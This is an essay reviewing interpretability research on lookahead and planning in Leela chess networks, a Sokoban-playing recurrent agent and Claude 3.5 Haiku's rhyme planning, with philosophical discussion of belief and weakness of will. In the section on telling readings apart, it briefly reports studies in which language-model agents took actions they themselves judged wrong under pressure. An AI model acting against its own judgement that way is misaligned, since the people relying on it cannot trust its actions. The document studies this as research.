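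Work on BT4, a newer and stronger Leela network, supports the idea that the network processes separate lines of play. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) decomposed BT4's activations into features and found the 100 that most influenced each of its top two moves. On average, only 7% of the combined features appeared in both sets. The overlap was under 2% when BT4 strongly preferred one move and about 8% when it had no clear preference. When the preference was strong, removing a feature changed later features for the same move by an average of 67%, but those for the other move by only 1.8%. These results suggest that BT4 computes its candidate moves largely in parallel, though they cover everything that influences the two moves, not only information about the future.

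### The missing effect of the opponent's reply

The experiments found no sign that Black's reply is as important inside the network as White's next move, even though the sacrifice on g6 works only because Black has to take the knight. In the g6 puzzle, the reply lands on the same square as the first move, so patching can't separate the two. Jenner and colleagues also looked at puzzles where the squares differ, and the reply's target still had no comparable effect. Cruz found no type of puzzle in which a separate target square for the second or fourth move had a significant direct effect.

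The network nevertheless contains information about the opponent's replies. In five-move puzzles where every move lands on a different square, Cruz's probes predicted the target squares of both sides' moves with high accuracy. Oddly, the opponent's reply on the fourth move was harder to predict than the player's final move. Probes on the untrained network also did notably well on the first two moves, so some of the accuracy for the opponent's first reply may come from the board itself.

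The missing effect has several possible explanations. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the reply may be too obvious, since they selected puzzles with forced replies. They also point out that hiding the opponent's best reply need not make the first move look worse. If Leela lost the information that Black can take the knight, the knight move might look safer than before, and an experiment that measures how far the correct move's probability falls would miss this. The information may also be spread over several squares, so that patching one square at a time would have little effect.

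Lin and colleagues traced the same g6 puzzle through BT4 and found features at g6 representing that the h7 pawn defends that square. The network may represent the reply less as a future move than as a fact about the pawn on the current board. Either way, the weak effect makes it harder to say that the network acts on a belief about what its opponent will do.

### Selected puzzles, sacrifices and learned patterns

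These experiments all used positions where lookahead was especially likely. Jenner and colleagues kept only puzzles that Leela solves, because there is no reason to expect the best line to appear in its activations when it fails. They accept that their results don't show how often Leela looks ahead in ordinary games. Selection is less of a problem for the claim that it *sometimes* does, because the comparisons with other squares, other attention weights and an untrained network also used selected puzzles. Selection alone therefore can't explain why the third move stood out.

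*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* repeated the experiments on the original network, which still receives the game's history, using 23,601 puzzles that network solves. The pattern was the same, and the probe's accuracy was 90%, so the extra training probably did not create the effects. The effects also appear in puzzles that the network solves in its middle layers and then gets wrong, so they do not depend on a correct final answer.

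A more serious limitation is that the selected puzzles contain many sacrifices. In 83% of them, compared with 47% in the original collection, the first two moves land on the same square, usually because the opponent takes a piece that the player has offered. When Jenner and colleagues separated the two groups, most of their results showed the same pattern in both but were much weaker where the squares differed. The L12H12 result did not hold there, since zeroing the one special weight had less effect than zeroing all the others. That head seems mainly to handle positions where the opponent captures the piece that has just moved.

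One could also object that Leela has learned to recognise this kind of sacrifice as a pattern. *Chessformer* (2026) reports that a related chess network, which also treats each square as a sequence position, has features for tactical patterns such as forks and pins, and that these features are most active on the squares involved. A pattern for the g6 sacrifice might include h4 as the mating square, in which case patching h4 would disrupt it even if the network never computed what happens after the capture.

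The experiment with the piece-movement heads is the best reply to this objection. It followed a rule based on which piece moves third and where it lands, and it had large effects in most of the puzzles tested. If the network had memorised a separate pattern for each tactic, those patterns would not obviously depend on the same heads in this way. But a general enough pattern, such as one for any square from which a rook could give mate once a pawn has moved, would itself contain information about a later move. If the network uses this information to choose its first move, it is looking ahead, even if it does so by recognising a pattern. The evidence supports lookahead in this modest sense better than it supports a step-by-step calculation like a human player's.

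Nobody has a complete account of how the network looks ahead, but Lin and colleagues came closer by studying BT4. In the g6 puzzle, they found a cluster of features at h4 that represents an attack by the rook, and others that pass this information back to g6. In another position, where the enemy queen and rook threaten mate on h7, one feature represents that a knight can defend h7, and another passes this information back to the square the knight should move to. But these are individual examples, and the features only approximate the network's own computation.

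In one experiment, Lin and colleagues changed a state in a specific way instead of only disrupting it. White could checkmate by taking the h7 pawn with the queen, and BT4 gave this move a probability of 28.8%. A black rook on f7 defended g7 but not h7, and BT4 had a feature that marked the squares the rook defended. Lin and colleagues copied this feature's activation from g7 to h7, as if the rook also defended the pawn. The probability of the queen move fell to 9.3%. This makes sense because the capture would no longer be mate if the rook could take the queen.

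This is evidence of a content-appropriate effect, but it concerns which squares a rook defends now. Neither Jenner and colleagues nor Cruz ran the equivalent test for a future move. In the g6 puzzle, that test would involve making the network represent the rook giving mate on a different square.

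## What follows when the network finds the right move and plays another?

The original lookahead experiments used only puzzles that Leela solves. In *Iterative Inference in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) studied puzzles it gets wrong and found that the winning move often ranks first at an intermediate layer but not at the output. They presented this as evidence that the network's preferences don't develop smoothly from layer to layer. The revised paper, now titled *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, makes the stronger claim that Leela works out the winning line and learned preferences for safe play then override it. If so, a state can correctly represent a future move without determining which move the network plays now.

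### Reading a move from each layer

Sandmann and colleagues use a technique called the logit lens to see which move Leela's policy head would choose from an earlier layer. They set the contributions of all later layers to zero, keep the rescaling that those layers apply, and feed the result for all 64 squares to the unchanged policy head. Their version involves no training, whereas some others train a decoder to reproduce the final output, which would tend to hide any disagreement between the middle layers and the output.

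The moves read this way are weak but not random. In a tournament between the layers, ratings rose from 351 for the input to 1,117 for layer 11, 1,670 for layer 13 and 2,268 for the full network. (The numbering starts at 0, so layer 13 is the last but one.)

In one puzzle, the winning move is a queen capture on f1 with check, which forces mate on the next turn. Its probability is 88% at layer 12, 31% at layer 13 and 5.8% in the output, where Leela gives a higher probability to retreating the queen to c8. Sandmann and colleagues call such cases *forgotten puzzles*. They selected them with the filter from the original experiments, changed to require that the correct first move rank first at some middle layer but not in the output. Leela also had to give more than 50% probability to each of the player's later moves once the earlier moves had been played. This left 8,648 forgotten puzzles, more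 than a third as many as the solved ones. Other Leela networks of various sizes also have forgotten puzzles.

A middle layer can also rank the right move first just because it gives check or captures something. More than three quarters of the winning moves give check, more than three quarters capture something, and the early layers tend to favour captures. In the f1 puzzle, the queen capture already has 46% probability after the first layer, so a high ranking is not enough to show that Leela looked ahead.

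### Lookahead in the forgotten puzzles

Sandmann and colleagues repeated the original experiments on the forgotten puzzles. Patching the third move's target square again had an unusually large effect in the middle and late layers, though smaller than in solved puzzles. In attention head L12H12, one weight links the third move's target square to the first move's. Zeroing it lowered the correct move's log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. In 61.6% of them, this weight mattered more than the head's other 4,095 together. Probes identified the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. Probes on a random network also did worse on the forgotten puzzles, so the third move may simply be harder to decode in them.

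The information about the third move is therefore present, and it still raises the probability of the winning move. In the f1 puzzle, zeroing the L12H12 weight cuts the capture's final probability from 5.8% to 1.0%. The result is mixed by the standard of use, because changing the state changes the winning move's probability but not which move Leela plays.

It is less clear how often lookahead caused the winning move to rank first. Sandmann and colleagues took 2,068 puzzles in which patching had detected lookahead and the winning move still ranked first at layer 13. Zeroing the L12H12 weight moved it out of first place in 29.9% of them, compared with 9.8% for zeroing all the head's other weights. When they also cut a similar connection in L13H3, the figure rose to 44.4%. These are minimum estimates, since the information can travel by other routes. But the move stayed first in more than half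 of the puzzles, and a simple preference for checks and captures could still explain its ranking in those.

### Preferences for safe play

In 63.4% of forgotten puzzles, the winning move still ranks first after the last attention step. The change therefore comes mostly from the final feed-forward step, which processes each square separately.

Of the forgotten puzzles, where Leela finds the right move but plays another, 87.3% involve a sacrifice, and in 68.3% Leela plays a quiet move instead. The filter selects disproportionately for sacrifices, so a better comparison comes from an unfiltered set of 10,000 puzzles, where 57% of the forgotten puzzles involve a sacrifice, compared with 26% of the solved ones.

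To measure each layer's preferences, Sandmann and colleagues used hand-written formulas from Stockfish 8, an older chess engine, that score features such as king safety and threats. For each legal move m, they calculated how much the move would change a score, Δc(m), and weighted this by the probability π(m) that the layer gives the move:

preference = Σ π(m) · Δc(m).

In positions from ordinary computer games, the late layers increasingly favour moves that protect Leela's own king and reduce the opponent's threats.

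The researchers then steered layer 13 to reduce the influence of the opponent's threats on Leela's choice of move. This recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles that the researchers had not used to choose the intervention. On the unfiltered set, Leela solved 519 more puzzles but failed 129 that it had previously solved. Steering in random directions had much less effect.

The same steering also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that Leela had not solved at *any* layer. Leela had no forgotten solution to recover in those puzzles, so steering must work partly by making it play more boldly in positions where bold moves usually succeed. Steering at layer 2 gives better evidence of an override. In the 240 forgotten puzzles it recovered, the winning move's probability stayed close to its usual course through the middle layers, and about three quarters of the gain in log odds came in the final layer.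 Sandmann and colleagues can't yet say how the network implements the preference.

Leela might have played the wrong moves because it was trained to. To check, researchers took each forgotten puzzle and ran the search that had produced Leela's training data. The resulting target put 93.1% of its weight on the correct move on average, and ranked it first in 99.4% of puzzles. Leela would therefore have been trained to play the solution if these positions had come up, which they probably never did. The final layer helps in most positions. On solved puzzles, the output is nearly always closer to the training target than layer 13 is, but on forgotten puzzles layer 13 is closer in 77.5% of cases. The late preference seems to be a generally useful tendency that is misapplied to these puzzles.

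### Does Leela know the move is better?

In 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, the value head gives a higher probability of winning after the correct move than after the move Leela chooses. Sandmann and colleagues obtained these values by making each move on the board and running the network again on the new position, so they show what Leela can recognise after the sacrifice, but not whether it already represented that move as better when it chose. A human player can also miss a sacrifice and see at once that it wins when somebody else plays it. The filter's requirement that Leela find the later moves has the same limitation, because it also uses separate runs.

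At the puzzle position, the value head gives average probabilities of 21.6% for a win, 42.1% for a draw and 36.3% for a loss. After the correct move, the win probability rises to 75.6%. In the f1 puzzle, it rises from 1.4% to 99.8%. Sandmann and colleagues accept that there is "no same-input contradiction" between the two heads. The rise after the correct move also explains why the full engine rarely makes these mistakes, since its search evaluates the position after the sacrifice. With a budget of 2,048 positions, the engine plays the correct move in 99.1% of forgotten puzzles.

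The value head also misses the solution when it estimates a 21.6% chance of winning. It learned from games in which the search chose the moves, and the search nearly always finds these solutions, so a good prediction would have been a likely win. The estimate is close to what we would expect if Leela chose moves using the policy head's probabilities. Averaging the values after every legal move, weighted by those probabilities, gives 23.0%. The winning move accounts for 12.8 points of this, because it has a 16.9% chance of being played and about a 75.7% chance of winning if it is. But the value head reads only the final activations, so an earlier layer might still have represented the line as winning.

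### A belief that something else outweighed

Functionalists hold that a belief leads to its usual actions only when other things are equal. Someone who expects rain may leave her umbrella behind because her hands are full. So Leela's failure to play the winning move doesn't prove that it lacked the relevant belief. But if every failure could be explained this way, even a state that never affects action could count as a belief. The explanation applies only if something interfered, and the state should have its usual effect once the interference is gone.

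The lookahead state does fairly well on this test. It still raises the odds of the winning move, and weakening Leela's preference for safe play usually leads it to play that move. We would expect this if Leela had a belief about the winning line and something else outweighed it.

Weakness of will requires more than finding the right move and playing another. On Donald Davidson's definition, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008), a weak-willed agent intentionally does one thing while believing that she could do another and judging that the other would be better, all things considered. The encyclopedia gives Michael Bratman's example of Sam, who keeps drinking wine while insisting that it would be best to stop. The action must conflict with what the agent thinks "at the time of action", as *Multiplicity Self Narrative and Akrasia* (2014) puts it, so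 Sam would not be weak-willed if he had thought it best to stop an hour ago but had since changed his mind. To resemble Sam, Leela would need a judgement that the sacrifice is the better move, and that judgement would have to last until the output. The value head's reading at the puzzle position is evidence against this.

The preference for safe play may also be less like a temptation than a rival belief that sacrifices of this kind usually fail. Agolli (2026), in *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?*, describes an AI agent that correctly concludes that some software has a security flaw, then hears from a reliable evaluator that investigations like this one are usually defective. The warning happens to be wrong, so giving up the conclusion would be a mistake, but not one made out of weakness. A chess player who calculates a sacrifice, distrusts her calculation and plays safe is in a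 similar position.

### A partial result

Davidson also distinguished judging that the reasons one has considered favour an action from concluding outright that the action is better. The encyclopedia compares the first judgment to Hercule Poirot noticing that the evidence points to Colonel Mustard before deciding that Mustard is guilty. Similarly, a middle layer might compute that a line looks promising without the network reaching a conclusion about it. Cruz's evidence that Leela can follow more than one line at a time fits this, since Leela can't settle on all of them.

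Solved puzzles make this reading more plausible. In one of them, layer 12 gives 52% to a rook move to h6, and the output then gives 88% to the correct knight sacrifice on g3. It would be strange to say that Leela believed at layer 12 that the rook move was best. If ranking first at layer 12 is not a belief in that case, it is not a belief when the move is right either. On this reading, no belief failed to cause an action in the forgotten puzzles, so we don't need the functionalist's proviso to explain them.

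This argument works better for the ranking of moves than for the information about the third move, which affects the output in a similar way in solved and forgotten puzzles. A functionalist identifies a state by what it normally does, so anyone who counts this information as a belief in the solved puzzles has a reason to count it as one in the forgotten puzzles too. Leela might represent that the capture on f1 allows mate without concluding that the capture is the best move. On the current evidence, this seems more likely than Leela fully judging the capture to be best and then acting against that judgement.

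### Two processes and no single believer

It may also be a mistake to ask what Leela as a whole believes in these positions. Davidson later suggested that weakness of will makes most sense if a mind contains partly independent sub-systems, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Weakness of Will*. In Leela, certain attention heads carry information about future moves, while the final feed-forward step is mostly responsible for overriding the solution.

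Having separate parts doesn't rule out a single believer, since human brains have parts too. A functionalist would ask whether the parts work together. If the final step lowers the score of every sacrifice by the same amount, whatever the sacrifice leads to, it doesn't use information about the winning line. The two processes then push the output in opposite directions, as a heater and an open window do to a room's temperature. Each would have its effect "other things being equal", but only in the sense that the heater does. If the final step instead lowers a sacrifice's score less when mate is certain, information about the line is entering a common decision, and it makes more sense to speak of one believer whose belief was outweighed.

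### How to tell the readings apart

Research on language models shows what such an experiment needs. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a model that moves around a small grid to fetch a key and open a door. In three of their examples, the model correctly reported that its chosen direction was blocked but went that way anyway. These reports came from separate runs, so they raise the same doubt about timing as Leela's values. For their main measure, the researchers used probes to estimate what the model represented about its situation as it acted. They inferred from its choices how much it valued each outcome, then calculated how much value it lost by not taking the best action given the probes' estimate. The average loss fell from 0.467 to 0.268 after the model had reasoned in writing. They note that the measure does not identify the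 cause of each failure.

A second requirement is to test the model without the supposed temptation. In about 19% of selected scenarios in *Principled Under Pressure* (2026), a language model took an action it had judged wrong. Removing the pressure to misbehave lowered the rate by only 10 percentage points, so temptation did not explain all of the mismatch.

For Leela, researchers could build pairs of boards on which the same sacrifice wins or fails because of one small detail. They could train a probe to distinguish the two cases using activations at the puzzle position, then apply it at every layer on the forgotten puzzles. If the probe still detects a win at the final layer but Leela plays a safe move, that would support an outweighed belief. If the probe never detects a win, Leela probably had only a partial result. If it detects a win at earlier layers but not at the final one, Leela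 may have reached a conclusion and dropped it, which would be closer to a change of mind than to weakness of will. An easier first attempt would be to read the value head at every layer, as Sandmann and colleagues did with the policy head.

To test for competing processes, researchers could edit the signal from "wins" to "fails" and back, and measure how strongly the final layer suppresses the sacrifice. Constant suppression would suggest two processes that don't share information, while suppression that weakens when the signal is set to "wins" would suggest a single decision. They should also run the probe with and without steering against safe play. A belief that was already there should look the same in both cases. If the signal appears only with steering, the steering produced the conclusion rather than allowing the network to act on one it had already reached.

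## Can a network given no model of its world build and evaluate plans?

Unlike Leela, the Sokoban agent had no search program to imitate. It learned from reward alone, with no built-in model of the game. A Sokoban level can also take dozens of steps, whereas the evidence for lookahead in Leela fades after about seven moves.

In Sokoban, the player pushes a box by walking into it but can't pull a box or push two at once, so a box pushed into a corner is permanently stuck. Levels in these experiments have four boxes and four targets in an 8-by-8 area. The agent earns 1 point for pushing a box onto a target and 10 for finishing the level. It loses 1 point for pushing a box off a target and a small amount for every step. Pushing a box onto the nearest target can therefore earn a point immediately but make the level unsolvable.

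Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, introduced this type of agent, the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM or DRC. In the version that later researchers studied most, three layers update a board-shaped memory in three rounds, or *ticks*, before each step in the game. To update a square's memory, a layer combines the values on that square and its eight neighbours, using the same weights everywhere on the board. (Each square also receives a summary of the whole board.)

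### Behaving like a planner

Guez and colleagues took what they called a behaviourist approach, testing whether the agent does what a planner should be able to do. A planner should cope with new levels, and the DRC solved 99% of those in the main test set, compared with 96% for the next best network. Its performance fell little when levels had up to seven boxes. A planner should also learn from fewer examples, and a DRC trained on just 10,000 levels did only 6.5 percentage points worse on new levels than on its training levels. A planner should also benefit from extra time. When the researchers held the agent still for up to ten steps at the start of a level, its results on medium-difficulty levels improved by about 5%, while a simpler recurrent network did not improve.

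A network with many learned heuristics could produce much of this behavior. New levels contain many familiar local patterns, and extra time would help any network that needs several ticks to carry information across the board, even if it doesn't predict the results of a push. Guez and colleagues asked whether a network that imitated a planner almost perfectly should count as planning, and they chose to answer without considering its inner workings. However, whether an agent's internal states guide its actions as beliefs do depends on those workings.

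Bush and colleagues designed a more specific behavioural test. One box stands next to a target at the mouth of a corridor, and another box and target lie at the far end. Pushing the first box straight onto its target earns a point but seals the corridor. When the corridor was 2 squares long, the agent solved at least half of the levels without extra time steps. When it was 14 squares long, the agent needed three extra time steps to do as well. This is consistent with the agent working back from the far end of the corridor, which would take more time in a longer corridor. But the test shows only that distance matters, not what the network computes in the meantime.

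### A plan made of arrows

To show that the agent plans, Bush and colleagues had to find plans inside it, evidence that it evaluates them, and an effect on its actions. They began by asking two questions about every square on the board:

- Will the agent step onto this square again, and if so, from which direction?
- Will the agent push a box off this square, and if so, in which direction?

Each question has five possible answers: up, down, left, right and never. The correct answers depend on what the agent goes on to do, so the researchers could label a position only after the level had ended. The answers form arrows when drawn on the board, tracing the paths of the agent and the boxes.

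The probes were linear and read only the 32 numbers that one layer stores for one square. Each answer has its own F1 score, which for "up" is high only if most of the probe's "up" answers are right and it finds most of the real "ups". In layer 2, the scores for the four push directions were all above 0.91. A probe that read only the raw contents of the same square scored zero for three directions and 0.31 for the fourth. A single square's contents reveal almost nothing about where a box will go, so this comparison is weak. But when Bush and colleagues gave both probes a 3 by 3 block of squares, the raw board still gave scores of only about 0.4, compared with at least 0.93 for the agent's memory. The network had gathered information from elsewhere on the board and stored it at the square the information was about.

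The agent's plan records where things will go, but does not seem to directly record when, as a list of timed actions would. Probes predicting the agent's actions one to ten steps ahead did only slightly better with the agent's memory than with the raw board.

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained their own DRC and found similar arrows. On hard levels, their probe predicted box movements up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy.

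### How the plan develops

Bush and colleagues held the agent still for the first five steps of 1,000 levels to watch its plans form. This gave the agent 15 extra ticks, over which the arrows became steadily better at predicting what it later did. That could mean only that the agent was settling on a route, good or bad. But it also solves more levels with the extra time, so the later plans are probably better too. Among versions of the agent saved during the first 50 million steps of training, those with more readable arrows also gained more from extra time.

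Taufeeque and colleagues noticed that the agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, although every step reduces its reward. It seems to do this mostly when its plan is unfinished, which gives it extra time to plan. At the start of these circles, the probe's F1 score for the box routes averaged 51%, compared with 68% at similar points in other levels. The score then rose faster than usual, by 0.96 percentage points per step instead of 0.60. When the researchers forced the agent to wait six steps first, about three quarters of the early circles disappeared.

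Evidence that the agent *evaluates* its plans is harder to find. Bush and colleagues show examples of the arrows changing from tick to tick. In one level, the arrows first show a box going down a short corridor, where it would cut the agent off from another box and its target. A little later, they show a longer route that leaves the corridor open. In other levels, arrows lead from two boxes to the same target, and the agent then redirects one of the boxes. The researchers also changed some levels while the agent was playing. When they built a wall across a planned route, the agent found another route in all five examples shown. When they removed a wall to open a shorter route, it switched in only three of five.

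Bush and colleagues describe this evidence as qualitative. They chose the examples, and the replacement of a bad plan with a better one does not prove that a prediction about the bad plan caused the change.

### Making the agent take the long way round

To test whether plans influence action, Bush and colleagues edited the arrows by steering. At a chosen square, they added a probe's learned direction for the desired answer to the agent's memory. They built 200 levels in which the agent could take a short or a long path to the boxes, and another 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. The agent normally chooses the short one. They added "never" to squares on the short route and an arrow at the start of the long one, and counted a success only if the agent then solved the level the long way. As a control, they added directions from probes with random weights, scaled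 to a similar size.

| Edited plan | Probe | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's path | Trained | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's path | Random | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route | Trained | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route | Random | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The random directions succeeded surprisingly often, perhaps because almost any disturbance along the short route can divert the agent from it. Their results also varied widely between probes. The trained directions did much better at every layer, most clearly for box routes at layer 3.

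A different experiment gives better evidence that an edit's effect fits what the edit represents. Bush and colleagues returned to 200 levels in which a careless first push seals a corridor, none of which the agent solved without extra time. They added a single arrow at the mouth of the corridor, representing that the agent would step onto that square on its way in, and left the plan for the box alone. In layer 2, this edit was highly successful at getting the agent to push the box out of the way and solve the level. The network itself adjusted the plan for the box to keep the entrance clear, so one part of the plan can shape another.

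Bush and colleagues had designed these levels for the purpose. On standard hard levels, Taufeeque and colleagues found weaker effects. Editing a box's arrow produced the intended push in 49.3% of cases, or 82.5% when they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any worked. Editing the agent's own path had little effect, with 7.1% and 20.7% by the same two measures.

Many of the failures involved pushes that would have trapped the box against a wall. The network may have rejected the edited plan for that reason, which would be a sign of evaluation. Taufeeque and colleagues also suggest that the edits may have failed simply because they changed only one square, while the memory of the other squares still contained the old plan.

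### Where the plan is stored

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) then asked how the weights produce the arrows. Each layer has 32 *channels*, and each channel stores one number for every square of the board. They inspected all 96 channels across the three layers and found 59 that hold planned movements, which they named *path channels*. In a "push right" channel, a high value on a square means that a box there will go right. Researchers can therefore read the plan directly from the individual numbers, without a probe.

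Some path channels cover roughly the next ten steps and others cover later ones. When two boxes will cross the same square in different directions, the network keeps the second push in a long-term channel until the first has happened, then transfers it to a short-term one.

To test these labels, the researchers erased a group of channels' values from the previous step and let the network recompute them from the current board. Erasing the 59 path channels lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 lowered it by 10.5%. Because group size could explain part of this difference, the researchers also erased a random 37 of the path channels, and the share still fell by 41.3%. The agent clearly relies on the path channels to store its plan, but the other channels also contribute, and they include channels for the next action and for the positions of targets.

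Editing the box channels directly made the agent take a different action, chosen by the researchers, in 86.3% of cases, slightly more than with the 2024 probes. The gain was much larger for the agent's own movements, from 20.7% with the probes to 53.2% with direct editing. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the probes had also picked up channels that only correlate with the plan.

### How a path grows, stops and gives way

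A *kernel* is a small grid of weights that determines how the values in one channel affect nearby squares in the same channel or another. If the value for "push right" is high on a square, one kernel raises it on the next square to the right, where the box would be after the push. Another kernel raises it on the square to the left, from which a push right would bring a box to the current square. Paths therefore grow forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, by one square each time the network applies the kernels. Other kernels let paths turn corners, but have smaller weights, so paths tend to run straight for as long as possible.

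These *plan-extension kernels* encode the fact that pushing a box right in Sokoban moves it one square to the right. They are part of a transition model, and the network learned them without being trained to predict the next state of the board. The network has this knowledge in its weights, but whether knowledge stored there could count as a belief is a separate question.

Walls and other obstacles put negative values into the path channels. The same kernels that extend a path also carry these negative values back along it, so the network erases a blocked path from its far end. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this in a level with a dead end by making the negative values at the wall positive. The network then planned a route through the wall. They repeated the test on cases, drawn from 512 levels, where part of a plan faded next to a negative value. Making that value positive prevented the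 fading in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels but only 48.9% for short-term channels, where negative values also have other functions.

One such function is competition, in which short-term channels for different directions suppress each other on the same square. In a level with two equally good routes, both appeared at first, but the slightly stronger one soon eliminated the other. When the researchers cut the connections between the channels for the two directions, both routes remained.

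If the kernels build the plans, strengthening them should produce longer plans. The agent trained on 10-by-10 boards, including the outer walls. On a 40-by-40 board, its planned paths faded after 10 to 15 squares and it failed. It solved the level after the researchers scaled up the weights that maintain these paths. The paper's main text gives the scaling factor as 1.4, but its detailed account gives 1.2 and shows the plan getting stuck in a loop at 1.4.

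### A small grid worked by hand

The following level has one box and one target, with walls all around the outside.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | | | wall | wall |
| **B** | | box | | wall |
| **C** | | | wall | wall |
| **D** | | | | target |

If the agent pushes the box right, the box will get permanently stuck in B3, which has walls on three sides. The agent has to reject this push before making it.

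The network's real arithmetic involves many channels at once, but four invented rules illustrate the idea. In each round, a path copies its value onto the next square. A push into a wall adds −1 to the square it starts from. In the next round, that square's negative total is added to the square before it on the path. On any square, the network chooses the direction with the highest value. Suppose that on the box's square, "right" starts at 0.6 and "down" at 0.5.

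| Round | Path from the box | Path from the target | Right at B2 | Down at B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Starts at B2, with "right" ahead | Push right from D3 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 2 | Extends to B3, with value 0.6 | Push right from D2 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 3 | Meets the wall at B4, so B3 falls to −0.4 | Push down from C2 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 4 | The −0.4 reaches B2, so "down" wins | Joins the box's path | 0.2 | 0.5 |

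In round 3, the value at B3 is 0.6 − 1 = −0.4. In round 4, "right" at B2 becomes 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, which is below 0.5. A push down from B2 takes the box to C2, which the path from the target already reaches. The complete plan is down, down, right, right. The agent can carry it out by pushing twice from above, walking round to D1 and pushing twice from the left.

### Does this count as evaluation?

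In the example, the network rejects "right" because that path leads into a wall. It therefore evaluates plans by their predicted consequences, at least in the sense of checking whether a path can be completed. It is less clear that it rates one workable path above another. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) looked for a value attached to each plan and found none. They concluded, with low confidence, that the agent does not generate several plans and select the one with the best predicted outcome.

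In later work, Taufeeque and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from the competition between paths. They suggest that the values in the path channels act as a rough score of how good each push is, since targets raise these values and obstacles lower them. They therefore call the network a *mesa-optimizer*, a system that has learned to pursue a goal through internal reasoning.

The score differs somewhat from what training rewarded. Each step reduces the reward, so a shorter route is better if all else is equal. In one experiment, the researchers started the network with two partly built paths, 13 and 7 squares long, each missing its last two squares. The network chose the longer path, which reached the target with a higher value because the kernels favour straight lines. When the longer path was missing three squares and the shorter one two, it chose the shorter. In ordinary play, the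 network predicts whether a path will work but does not compare lengths. It tends to choose short paths because they have fewer squares to fill and so usually connect first.

This evaluation is more limited than a person's comparison of two routes on a map. It still satisfies Bush and colleagues' definition, which allows an agent to predict consequences by any method. It also goes beyond what researchers have shown for Leela, because here they can trace how a wall leads the network to reject a plan and how that rejection affects the next push.

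### A convenient network on a convenient board

The DRC suits Sokoban unusually well. Its memory has the same layout as the board, a push affects only neighbouring squares, and boxes and targets are obvious starting points for building a path from either end. Bush and colleagues found similar plans in DRCs with different numbers of layers and ticks. They also report preliminary evidence from a Sokoban network with no recurrence, which seems to refine its plan from layer to layer. The evidence was less clear for a DRC that played a version of Pac-Man. Probes found little sign of the stepping arrows that worked in Sokoban. Probes for arrows limited to the next 16 steps did better, but Bush and colleagues think even these arrows only correlate with whatever the agent actually uses to plan.

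Taufeeque and colleagues found path channels, extension kernels and competition in four more DRCs that they trained from different random starting weights. The mechanism is therefore not specific to one training run, although all five networks have the same design and play the same game.

Their account of the network is also incomplete. They could not interpret 21 of its 96 channels, and they can't explain how it decides to leave one box for a while and work on another. Sometimes slightly changing an obstacle or moving the agent by one square makes the network choose a different plan, even though the change doesn't make that plan any better. Some of its choices probably depend on heuristics that nobody has identified.

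## Does a language model choose its ending before writing towards it?

The Sokoban agent stores its route on the squares the route will cross, but a language model that chooses a later word in advance has to store that word at a position already in the text. Rhyming verse is a good place to look for such advance choices, because the end of one line limits how the next can end.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model Anthropic released in October 2024, completes a couplet. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

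The model might have improvised the rhyme, writing most of the line before selecting an ending at the last position. Some features there would raise the probability of words that rhyme with "grab it", others would raise the probability of words that suit a hungry carrot thief, and the model would output "rabbit" because it fits both. But an improvised line may reach a point where no word both rhymes and makes sense. Alternatively, the model might have selected the ending first and written the line to fit. Lindsey and colleagues expected improvisation. The couplet would read the same either way, so they had to examine the model's internal computation.

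### How an attribution graph works

An *attribution graph* is a diagram of how features influenced one another in producing a particular output. Researchers draw it from the readable substitute model that Ameisen and colleagues train. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, this substitute replaces the feed-forward steps with 30 million features. Its activations never quite match the real model's, so for each prompt the researchers add *error nodes*, which supply the difference but have no interpretation. They also copy the real model's attention weights for that prompt and hold them fixed.

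The direct effect of one feature on another is then a simple product:

effect of s on t = (activation of s) × (weight of the connection from s to t).

In a made-up example, a feature for an "-it" rhyme has an activation of 4 and a connection to a "rabbit" feature with a weight of 0.5, so it adds 2 to that feature's input. A feature's total input is the sum of these contributions, so researchers can start at the output word and trace what contributed to it. A short prompt can produce millions of connections, so a program removes the least influential parts, typically leaving a tenth of the nodes but about 80% of the explained behaviour. The researchers then group related features by hand.

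The error nodes make the substitute's output exactly match the real model's on the prompt being studied, but the substitute may compute that output differently. The error nodes can also hide important steps, and the graph shows what information the attention heads moved but not why they moved it. A graph therefore still has to be tested on the real model, and Lindsey and colleagues rely most on how changing the features affects the model's output. When they change features, they hold the earlier layers at chosen values, which guarantees some of the predicted effects on other features.

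### From "grab it" to "rabbit"

The graph for the word "rabbit" did not look like improvisation. Much of the important activity was at the line break, which is a token of its own between the two lines. The graph suggests the following steps:

1. Features at "it", the last word of the first line, activate features for rhymes with "eet", "it" and "et".
2. These rhyme features activate features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break. Other features there favour parts of the word, such as the "ab" sound in "grab".
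3. As the model chooses the word "like", the "rabbit" features promote features for comparisons, which are usually active before phrases such as "like a".
4. At the end of the line, the "rabbit" features promote features that make the model output "rabbit".

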